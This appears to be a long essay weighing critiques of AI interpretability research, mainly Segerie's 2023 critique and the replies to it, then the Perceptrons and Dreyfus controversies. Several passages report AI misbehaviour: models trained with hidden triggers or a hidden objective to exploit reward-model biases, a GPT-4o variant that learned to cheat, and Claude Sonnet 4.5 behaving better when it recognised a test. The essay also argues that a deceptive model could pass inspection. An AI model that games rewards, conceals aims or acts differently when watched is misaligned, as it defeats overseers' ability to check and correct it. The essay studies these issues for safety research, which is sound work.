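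A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that uses this fact to recover the directions. It copies the first network's activations by way of a much longer list in which most entries are zero. If x is an activation, the first step computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where f has many more entries than x, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second step builds the copy:

x̂ = Vf + c.

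The columns of V have a fixed length, and each is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry of f is highest and give that entry a label, such as "legal text". To check the label, they can raise or lower the entry inside the model and see whether the output changes as expected.

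A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. Researchers take labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a single direction that separates the two groups. They have to know what they are looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might find features that nobody thought to look for.

### A critic who had taught the subject

In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a list of 20 theories of impact for interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) went through the list and rejected most of it. Segerie had taught interpretability and, by his own account, sent too many students into the field. He recalls that after his talk on the dangers of AI and a presentation on interpretability, someone told him they didn't understand the point of interpretability.

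His main claim was that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, there is probably a better way to achieve it. On this view, the research could succeed on its own terms and still have little counterfactual value. He warned readers that he had deliberately overstated some claims so that people would argue with him about precise points.

Segerie attacked two of Nanda's theories at greatest length. One was that interpretability would help to predict future systems. Nanda's example was induction heads, parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form rather suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities quickly. Segerie replied that researchers had learned this by measuring the model's performance as it trained, and that interpretability only showed what else happened at the same moment. He added that researchers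 had also noticed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later begins to solve new ones, before they looked inside the network for an explanation. He asked whether there were any counterexamples.

The other theory was that interpretability could reveal whether a model is deceptive. Segerie took this to be most people's main reason for working on it, and gave several arguments against it. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, only the top two of which would help much against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, and searching its activations beforehand would then reveal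 none, even if the model would seize power when it could.

Segerie said these arguments about deception were among the parts of the post he was most confident in. Another was his case against enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. An ability such as hacking comes from many harmless features working together. Even a complete and correctly labelled list would not show whether a model that has features that represent lies will lie.

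He also thought interpretability might do harm by giving people a false sense of control and helping companies build more capable models, and that it took too many of the field's recruits. At the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. One of the organizers replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that participants had simply spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. The best theory of impact he could find for interpretability was outreach, because the subject attracts people so well.

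Segerie did not list results that would change his mind. He came closest when he asked for counterexamples and, in the part of the post on senior researchers, wished that DeepMind and OpenAI would write down what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. He did make one testable prediction. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, he wrote, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

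### Not seeing how

In the most upvoted reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before it was understood, he said, and Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was worth doing simply because it was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

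Later in the thread he put the objection more sharply, saying that much of the post had the form "I don't see how X", and that of course nobody sees how to do X until someone invents a technique for it. If he is right, a critic's failure to imagine a use for early research is very weak evidence that it has none, because critics would fail in the same way whether or not a use existed.

Segerie answered that Ngo's defence would protect any research, including research that really is useless, so people still have to compare agendas by their particular difficulties. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback, and he thought interpretability met this test. The test excludes some agendas, but it selects for good science in general, and a field can meet it for decades without making AI any safer.

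Stephen Casper, whose critique of the field had informed Segerie's, said that people had been expressing the same hopes for seven years or more and that the successes didn't match the effort. Ngo's argument is strongest when a field is new, and it weakens each year that nobody invents the technique.

It also applies to only part of the post. Ngo was right to discount Segerie's remark that he didn't understand how looking at random bits of a model would help with deception, because Segerie was only reporting his own failure to see how. But the factory robot example gives a positive reason to expect that an inspection could find nothing wrong with a model that would later betray its makers. A new technique for reading activations doesn't remove that reason, or the one the gun feature gives.

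Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, held a view closer to Ngo's but gave more detail. He saw interpretability as a bet on new affordances, meaning things other alignment methods could use. In debate, for instance, one AI might criticise its opponent's thinking as well as its statements. He didn't try to work backwards from such uses to this year's projects, but he did want researchers to apply their tools to practical tasks. He thought this would check their understanding, because someone who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. He didn't particularly expect the tools to beat other methods yet.

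Shah also noticed that two of Segerie's objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. The objections were that interpretability could help companies build more capable AI, and that training against an interpretability tool could teach a model to fool the tool. Shah suggested that the post should have been called "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance work, and he had picked interpretability partly as a narrower target on which to practise his writing. So the post was partly an argument for leaving technical work altogether, which a reader looking for a comparison of technical agendas might not expect.

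Hubinger complained that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability but had left out his view that the alternatives were harder still. The omission matters because the claim is comparative. Abram Demski, who was thinking of doing more interpretability work, read the post to see whether it would change his mind and reported that it mostly hadn't. He wrote that much of its case was that existing work was unimpressive, and that one could simply do better work. He still thought anyone considering the field should read it.

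### How much of a network must someone explain?

Some replies amounted to agreement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean starting from small components and building up to an understanding of the whole, and he thought it would have to meet very ambitious goals to be useful. He thought broader methods that start from high-level questions had a clearer path to being useful.

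He also said that ambitious success would mean researchers could explain 90 percent of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. Roughly, an AI rebuilt from their explanations should work as well as one trained with 90 percent of the computing power. He guessed that the explanation could be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

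Results at the time were a long way from this. One well-known study of the neurons that detect curves in images explained about half of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. But early training removes most of the loss with little computing power, and Greenblatt thought the study had probably explained well under 10 percent of what the network had learned. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copies, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder copies only a single layer, and copying an activation is easier than explaining it, so even this result fell far short of Greenblatt's standard.

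Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, defended the field in a public debate with Segerie in September 2023, published as a transcript titled *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023). He said that most current work was very bad and that it was of basically no practical use, but he thought this was normal for a new science, since early quantum mechanics wasn't useful for anything either.

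Bushnaq's reason for optimism was mathematical. A large network can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on examples it has never seen. A function that only stored its training data couldn't do that, so the network must in some sense be running a simpler program than its number of parameters would lead one to expect. For example, the rule y = abx has two parameters, but only their product matters. If the data require ab = 3, every pair with that product fits equally well, so the rule is as simple as one with a single parameter. He said that trained networks contain an enormous amount of this redundancy.

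Bushnaq concluded that researchers were looking at the wrong units. Someone who recorded a laptop's transistors and looked for the one that runs the web browser would not find it, even though the laptop runs orderly programs that people can understand piece by piece. Segerie objected that some knowledge has no short description, such as the endgames that chess players memorise. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are like a database, which researchers can separate from the rest of the program.

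This is a good argument that some shorter description exists, but a description can be much shorter than a trillion parameters and still fill Greenblatt's 200,000 pages. We could also know that it exists without knowing how to find it. Segerie thought it would be easier to write a comparable system from scratch than to work out what an existing one is doing. Bushnaq had an approach in mind but withheld the details because he feared they would help people build more powerful AI, so the audience couldn't judge it.

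*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a 2025 post, grants critics that telling deception apart from harmless randomness inside a network's weights is probably impossible in general, in the strict sense used in complexity theory. For example, a network's bad behaviour could be locked behind something like a digital signature, so that nobody without the key could find it. But the post argues that training produces only networks that can be learned in small steps, and these are unlikely to contain anything so well hidden. Turing's theorem likewise leaves room for a modest checker, and the post is right that a proof about all networks doesn't settle what researchers can do with the ones that companies train. The argument is less reassuring if a capable model has itself learned to hide things.

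If the science is young, comparing its tools with older methods may be premature. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discussed supporting such work as a kind of industrial policy, in which one subsidises work that isn't competitive yet because it seems promising. A subsidised industry can stay uncompetitive for as long as the subsidy lasts, so someone has to say what maturity would look like. The participants in the dialogue tried to do this by identifying which projects, if they succeeded, would make them substantially more positive about the field.

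### The critic marks his own post

About a year and a half after his critique, Segerie reviewed each of its claims and estimated how likely it was to have been right. Authors rarely review their critiques of other people's work this way.

| Claim in 2023 | His later estimate that he was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| There is no clear way to reverse-engineer a whole model | over 90% |
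| It creates a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Its best theory of impact is outreach | 70–90% |
| Whatever one wants from it, other methods probably do better | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception with it is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all of a model's features is not feasible | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability would help make AI more capable | 10–30% |
| Once it becomes useful, it will be too dangerous to publish | under 10% |

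He said he had become more optimistic overall, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success, and he was surprised that it worked so well with more computing power. He was also surprised by methods that read or steer a model through simple directions in its activations. Anthropic had deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Segerie wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

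He didn't credit his critics' arguments with much of the change. The exception was Ngo's main point, that understanding is valuable in itself, which he admitted he had dismissed and should have treated more charitably.

He still had serious doubts about sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's captured only about 65 percent of the variation in the activations. A team that trained one on a model with a hidden trigger, using only text without the trigger, would probably find no feature for the hidden behaviour. Anthropic hadn't used the features to remove harmful behaviour from its model, and he thought it unclear whether they beat simpler methods at any practical task. He did know of one company, Sieve, that reported steering a model more precisely with them than with other techniques. Its task used prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, where ordinary instructions tend to fail.

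He no longer thought that auditing for deception was out of reach, and proposed saying instead that it was currently much simpler without interpretability. But his advice about what the field should prioritise hardly changed. When Wentworth refuted one reason for an agenda, researchers tended to fall back on a weaker one and carry on. This critic similarly kept his verdict against an agenda after giving up several of his reasons for it. That may be sensible, since the verdict rested mostly on his view that governance matters more, which no result about autoencoders could affect. But it suggests that the other reasons mattered less to him than they seemed to in the 2023 post.

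### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A few months later Nanda's team gave a clearer answer to the question Segerie had left open. Their paper, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The difficult part of the test used prompts unlike those in the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

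Researchers had good reason to expect the autoencoders to do well here. A probe may learn an accidental pattern in its training examples, such as the harmful ones being shorter, and then fail on new data. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so a feature for harmful intent might match the concept more closely and work better on new data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoders' copies of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which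 suggests that the copies lack some of the information needed for detection.

The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in them, but it did not call them useless, and it had found them fairly helpful for noticing flaws in datasets.

Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with the usual methods on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured the autoencoders, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a particular dataset, but adding them to the usual methods gave no consistent advantage. *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, found that prompting a model steered it better than any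 of the interpretability methods tested, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detecting concepts.

These experiments support Segerie's comparative claim in the case of sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that researchers do better without interpretability. A linear probe also reads a model's activations, so the DeepMind test compared two ways of looking inside the model, and the one that takes less work did better. Segerie himself counted probes among the reasons for his greater optimism.

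All three comparisons also used concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance and could label, which is what probes are designed for. Autoencoders, unlike probes, were supposed to find things nobody had thought to look for, and the flaws they found in datasets are a small example. A safety researcher worried about unknown dangers would care more about this use, but it is much harder to score. A test would need something like a model with a planted flaw and a team that hasn't been told what the flaw is.

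Anthropic ran such a test in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. This is evidence against Segerie's view that auditing is much simpler without interpretability, but it is weaker than it seems because the successful teams could also search the training data. A developer with that data might find the objective from it alone.

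A result from OpenAI the same year is perhaps more awkward for him. Its researchers had trained a version of GPT-4o that learned to cheat at tasks. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, which looked at its answers, but a sparse autoencoder feature that they associated with a "toxic persona" had become more active. The change was therefore visible in the internal measure but not in the behavioural test. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, though, so this isn't the same as catching one that deliberately hides its aims.

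### The pragmatic turn

In May 2025 Nanda published "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". In 2022 he had listed auditing for deception among his theories of impact, but in the new post he argued against the common view that interpretability is the only dependable safeguard against an AI that lies. He argued that researchers can always miss something inside a model and can't easily prove that they haven't. He thought methods that study only behaviour also have serious limits, and he wanted interpretability to be one safeguard among several.

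So Nanda gave up the strong version of the theory and kept a weaker one. Segerie had asked whether interpretability could audit a model for deception. By 2025 Nanda thought that it could help but that nobody should rely on it, which is far from calling the research useless. Given Hubinger's factory robot, people should have expected roughly that answer in 2023.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and was the field's other prominent advocate, was growing more optimistic. In the spring of 2025 he wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success, though he worried that AI was advancing faster and the science might mature too late. He and Nanda had largely the same published results to go on, but Nanda's team had asked whether a tool beat a simpler one at a particular job, while Amodei was asking whether people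 would eventually understand these systems. Evidence can be encouraging on the second question even if it is discouraging on the first.

In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now wanted researchers to start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. Researchers would then try the simplest method that might work, and use elaborate tools only if simple ones failed.

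One of the clearest examples of such work came from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and its good behaviour might have depended on this. The researchers suppressed directions in its activations that represented the idea of being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more.

In 2023 Segerie had recommended evaluations over interpretability for nearly every such purpose. Here the evaluations themselves were in doubt, and a team that only watched the model's behaviour would have had no good way to tell whether it was behaving well because it was being watched. The method's results are open to question, since pushing activations away from their normal values can make a model behave oddly for other reasons. But the company used interpretability to do something that prompting could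 not obviously have done, on a model it was about to release.

Some people who value interpretability criticize the pragmatic turn. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses newer methods that explain a model's activations in ordinary language or answer questions about them. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation. Such a tool could report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation contains no such reasoning, and its users would then be monitoring something that isn't there. The post argues that being useful is different from understanding, though it doesn't call pragmatic work useless.

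A pragmatist can answer that researchers can test these explanations like any other instrument, on models where the answer is known. This works for flaws that researchers know how to plant. For other flaws, they would have to assume that a tool that is right about planted flaws is also right about natural ones, and a mechanistic explanation was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. The critics therefore have a point that researchers cannot fully answer with a score on a practical task. Segerie's warning about a false sense of control applies, if anything, more to a fluent explanation in English than to the pictures of neurons he had in mind.

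The negative results also did not persuade everyone that the older ambitions had failed. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts wrote that technical innovation had been incredibly fast and success stories were multiplying, but that researchers in the field still met responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Potts co-wrote *AxBench*, so he knew the disappointing results about sparse autoencoders well.

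### What happened to the arguments of 2023

Segerie's doubts about reverse-engineering have held up best. Nanda's team had as much reason as anyone to pursue it, but turned to other goals because they were disappointed with their progress. Their change of goals shows that some capable people stopped expecting to find Bushnaq's shorter description soon enough, though it doesn't prove that the description can't be found. When Segerie reviewed his post, he still knew of no successful use of interpretability to predict future systems, and the experiments of 2025 didn't test whether this was possible.

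The experiments also did not answer his best argument about deception, that a model with no present plan to betray anyone would give the probes nothing to find, however accurate they were. Nor did they address the distinction between knowing about lies and telling them. DeepMind's probe could recognise a harmful request in a user's prompt, but a probe that does this almost perfectly may still be poor at detecting whether the model itself intends harm.

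His claim that other methods would nearly always do better has held up less well. It was right about sparse autoencoders on known concepts but seems wrong about Sonnet 4.5. He himself had abandoned the fear that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish.

### What moved the researchers

Most of the people who changed course said results had changed their minds. Nanda's team put sparse autoencoders aside because of its own experiment and similar work elsewhere. Amodei cited breakthroughs. Segerie cited sparse autoencoders, which he became more hopeful about shortly before DeepMind became less hopeful. By contrast, Demski read the critique with an open mind and wasn't persuaded, and none of the defenders who answered Segerie in 2023 announced that they would stop.

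But argument probably had some influence on which experiments people ran. Shah, who in 2023 had told Segerie that practical tasks keep researchers honest, helped write up DeepMind's negative results in 2025. Nanda had taken part in the December 2023 dialogue about which projects would change the participants' minds. A researcher who thought a young science should be exempt from comparison with simpler methods would have had no reason to run the DeepMind test, and could have excused a bad result. Shah presented his view as one he already held, though, so Segerie can't take credit for the experiment.

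The change was also easier to make than the one Segerie had asked for. DeepMind's researchers gave up a favourite tool and an ambitious goal, but they kept their jobs, their skills and their belief that interpretability is worth doing. They also published the evidence against their own method and wrote a new theory of impact, with tasks on which the new work could visibly fail. This counts against seeing the change as the familiar retreat to a weaker claim, as Wentworth might. By the end of 2025, DeepMind had produced something close to the written plan Segerie had asked for in 2023.

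## Perceptrons and symbolic AI: two older programmes that critics declared hopeless

The argument over interpretability isn't finished, so nobody can yet say who judged it best, but two older arguments about AI have had more than fifty years to play out. In the 1960s, some researchers tried to build intelligent machines out of simplified neurons that learn from examples. Others worked on symbolic AI, writing programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Critics told both groups that their approach was hopeless. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT used theorems to argue against the neuron-based machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against symbolic AI from the way skilled people act, and Papert wrote a long reply to him.

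### A proof about one unit

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented his perceptron, a machine that learns to classify pictures, to the press in July 1958. Its basic part is the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 exactly when

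w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes "and", because only two active inputs reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives "or". Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and it makes four demands on the weights:

| Inputs | Output wanted | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

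Adding w₁ > θ to w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the condition for the inputs 1, 1 is w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training method can find them.

The proof needs every row of the table. Without the row for 0, 0, the threshold could be negative, and weights of −1 with a threshold of −1.5 would meet the other three conditions.

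One extra unit removes the obstacle. Let a hidden unit h output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. The final unit then outputs 1 when

x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

With one input on, the total is 1 and the output is 1. With both on, the hidden unit cancels them, so the total and the output are both 0.

Researchers knew all this well before Minsky and Papert published. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to show the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that multilayer networks can compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between.

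### What the theorems covered

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved a good deal more in *Perceptrons*. They studied a threshold unit that weighs the results of many small tests on a picture. They had to restrict the tests, because a test that covered the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. One restriction limited how many points each test could use. Under that restriction, they showed that deciding whether an odd number of points is on, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs, requires at least one test that uses every point.

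Another restriction limited how far apart a test's points may lie. Minsky and Papert showed that under this restriction the machine cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. A figure made of three long horizontal bars shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is loose, and if both go down, the top bar is loose. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down.

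Let T be the machine's total minus its threshold when both links go up, so T ≤ 0. Moving the left link down changes the total by a, and moving the right link down changes it by b. Either move alone makes the figure connected, so T + a > 0 and T + b > 0, and a and b must both be positive. No test is wide enough to cover both ends, so moving both links gives T + a + b, which is also above zero, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two links as the inputs.

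Minsky and Papert also raised practical objections. For some tasks, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture, so a machine that works on a small grid may be impossible to build for a large one. They saw little use in experiments on small models that did not account for this growth.

### What Minsky and Papert only believed

Minsky and Papert had no theorem of this kind for networks with several trainable layers. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that they saw no reason to suppose the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks, but they called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

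O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was a bad one, but they had labelled it as a judgement and invited others to overturn it.

Many readers treated the whole book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert blamed the field's habit of seeking a single verdict on each kind of machine. He said more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons *can* do. Some retellings got even the basic result wrong. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* says the book proved that a simple perceptron cannot compute "x OR y", which a single unit does easily.

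Papert had a reputation to defend, and he and Minsky had done a fair amount to encourage the misreading. In their introduction, they dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Papert admitted that there was some hostility behind the work, and that it was partly meant to stop money and effort going into neural networks. Minsky told Olazaran much the same, recalling that by 1965 people wanted funds for bigger machines that didn't seem to be leading to any progress.

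David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people also can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Rosenblatt wanted to build machines that approached human perception, so a perceptron's failure at such a task hardly counted against him. Block also said that perceptron researchers had regarded the simple machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as the finished design.

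Block was in effect claiming that the simple perceptron was a step toward something better. Alignment researchers fall back on the same claim about their own work when Wentworth criticises it, but the perceptron researchers had made it before anyone published a refutation. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including how to train several layers and how to tell a figure from its background. His publicity was much less careful. After the 1958 presentation, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

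### Who had already left

The dates make it doubtful that *Perceptrons* ended two of the three main neural network projects that Olazaran studied. Popular histories often blame the book for ending this research, and lecture slides by Naskrecki say it triggered a dramatic decline in the field.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had an effective rule for training one layer and spent years looking for one that would train several. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 his enthusiasm had dropped, but the one-layer rule was working very well in adaptive antennas. Modems and telephone echo cancellers later used it too, so research that had stalled as a route to intelligent machines produced some of the most widely used technology in telecommunications.

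A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up on perceptrons at about the same time. Charles Rosen recalled that the money was running out and each small advance was getting harder. Nils Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could. The group hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began building a robot called Shakey. Rosenblatt carried on with perceptrons, increasingly isolated, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

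So the book came too late to drive out Widrow or the SRI group. Its arguments may still have contributed to their leaving, because Minsky had been making many of them in public since the late 1950s and had advised SRI as a consultant. Olazaran describes the book as a final push. The book could also have kept newcomers away after 1969, but interviews with people who had already left cannot show whether it did.

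In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official reading of *Perceptrons*, that neural networks had to be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own resources and authority. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, he quotes an official at the Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, saying that another defence agency was spending much more on symbolic AI.

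Olazaran's conclusion rests partly on his assumption that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a scientific controversy, since the controversy decides which side counts as superior. But in his own interviews, a technical failure is a large part of the story. Widrow and Nilsson worked hard to train several layers and couldn't. People may flatter themselves when they remember such things more than twenty years later, but these two were reporting a failure, and Nilsson had already described the problem in print in 1965.

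### How neural networks returned

The missing training method was backpropagation. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change to a weight usually changes nothing and gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Backpropagation needs units whose output rises smoothly, for instance along the curve

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. Suppose w is a weight leading into a hidden unit with output h, y is the network's final output, and E is its error. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of w on the error:

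dE/dw = (dE/dy) × (dy/dh) × (dh/dw).

The training program calculates each factor, adjusts w slightly to reduce E, and does the same for every other weight. Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed. Naskrecki dates the revival to John Hopfield's networks of 1982 and a 1986 paper on backpropagation by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

The new networks could learn exclusive-or, but one had needed 2,232 repetitions, which didn't impress Papert. He didn't accept that faster computers explained the revival, because he thought researchers could easily have run the famous demonstrations in 1970. He also warned that the whole movement might be unsound, since nobody had shown that methods that worked on toy problems would work on problems of a realistic size.

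That was a fair question in 1988, but his expectation was wrong. Today's language models are networks with many layers and billions of weights, trained by backpropagation. Like the language researchers in Gao's 2024 comparison, Papert had taken small networks as a guide to large ones.

In a later interview Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that neural networks had escaped the limits described in *Perceptrons*. He was right that nobody had overturned the book's theorems, but they apply to machines with restricted tests and one layer of adjustable weights, and researchers had stopped building those.

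### Dreyfus against explicit rules

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, to evaluate the AI work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were leading there. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus accepted that their programs could solve certain specific problems, but concluded that they gave no insight into intelligence and that the approach was completely misguided. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a reference article, reports that Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic. Armer delayed Dreyfus's report, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

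Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that programs of this kind leave out three things people do when they think:

- They use fringe consciousness, an awareness of things they aren't attending to. A chess player may sense that one side of the board matters before examining any particular move.
- They tell the essential from the accidental, as a student does who sees which facts in a word problem matter.
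- They tolerate ambiguity. Someone told to "put it over there" can act without settling exactly where "there" is.

Dreyfus also divided intelligent activity into four types. He thought programmers could handle two of them, rote learning and problems simple enough to work out completely. The other two, games as complex as chess and everyday activities such as understanding a conversation, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain. In the report's summary, he traced the field's optimism to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. Anyone who believes this will see early success with an easy task as progress toward the hard ones.

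His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, reissued in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, develops the argument about rules. We can describe a planet's orbit with equations, but the planet doesn't solve them. In the same way, a rule may describe what a skilled person does without producing the behaviour. Rules also need interpreting. A driver who follows the rule "stop at red lights except in an emergency" must know what counts as an emergency. Another rule could define emergencies, but it would need interpreting too. Dreyfus concluded that at some point people simply grasp the situation they are in.

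This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write down everything a driver knows, but it doesn't prove that a machine can't drive. In a computer, the regress ends at the circuits, which respond to an electrical signal without needing a rule for how to respond. And a machine could learn to recognise an emergency from examples, without anybody writing the rule.

### The reaction, and a game of chess

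Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus had revived "the old game of generating curious arguments" about AI, and mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to play ping-pong. That claim was a weak point in Dreyfus's case, because robots have since learned to play table tennis at a respectable amateur level. But his argument about rules doesn't depend on how fast a mechanical arm can move.

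Dreyfus had provoked some of this. His title compares the researchers to alchemists, and he had suggested that they overstated their results. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. People defending a colleague's honesty are less likely to consider whether his critic is right about something else.

The best story Dreyfus's opponents had against him was about chess. In 1958 Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus's report described how badly the existing programs played and mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten one of them. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost.

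Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time. That is fair for his remark about the ten-year-old. But he had also listed chess among the activities that would have to wait for a different sort of computer. A decent program on an ordinary machine was some evidence against that, though not much, because Dreyfus was a weak player and the ten years Simon and Newell had given for a computer to become champion passed without one doing so.

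### Which of his claims held up

| What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules would not capture everyday understanding | Decades of attempts fell well short, and the systems that now converse fluently learned from examples |
| Complex games needed human ways of seeing the position | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions |
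| Everyday language needed an entirely different sort of computer | Language models run on digital chips, though the networks inside them owe more to Rosenblatt than to Newell and Simon |

Dreyfus was therefore right that hand-written rules would fail, but wrong about what digital computers could do. He had assumed that a computer could behave intelligently only if its programmers spelled out the rules of intelligent behaviour. A neural network does run on explicit rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding, not rules about emergencies or red lights. He made a different mistake about chess. Even if people need fringe consciousness to play well, Deep Blue showed that a machine can get the same result by a method no person could use.

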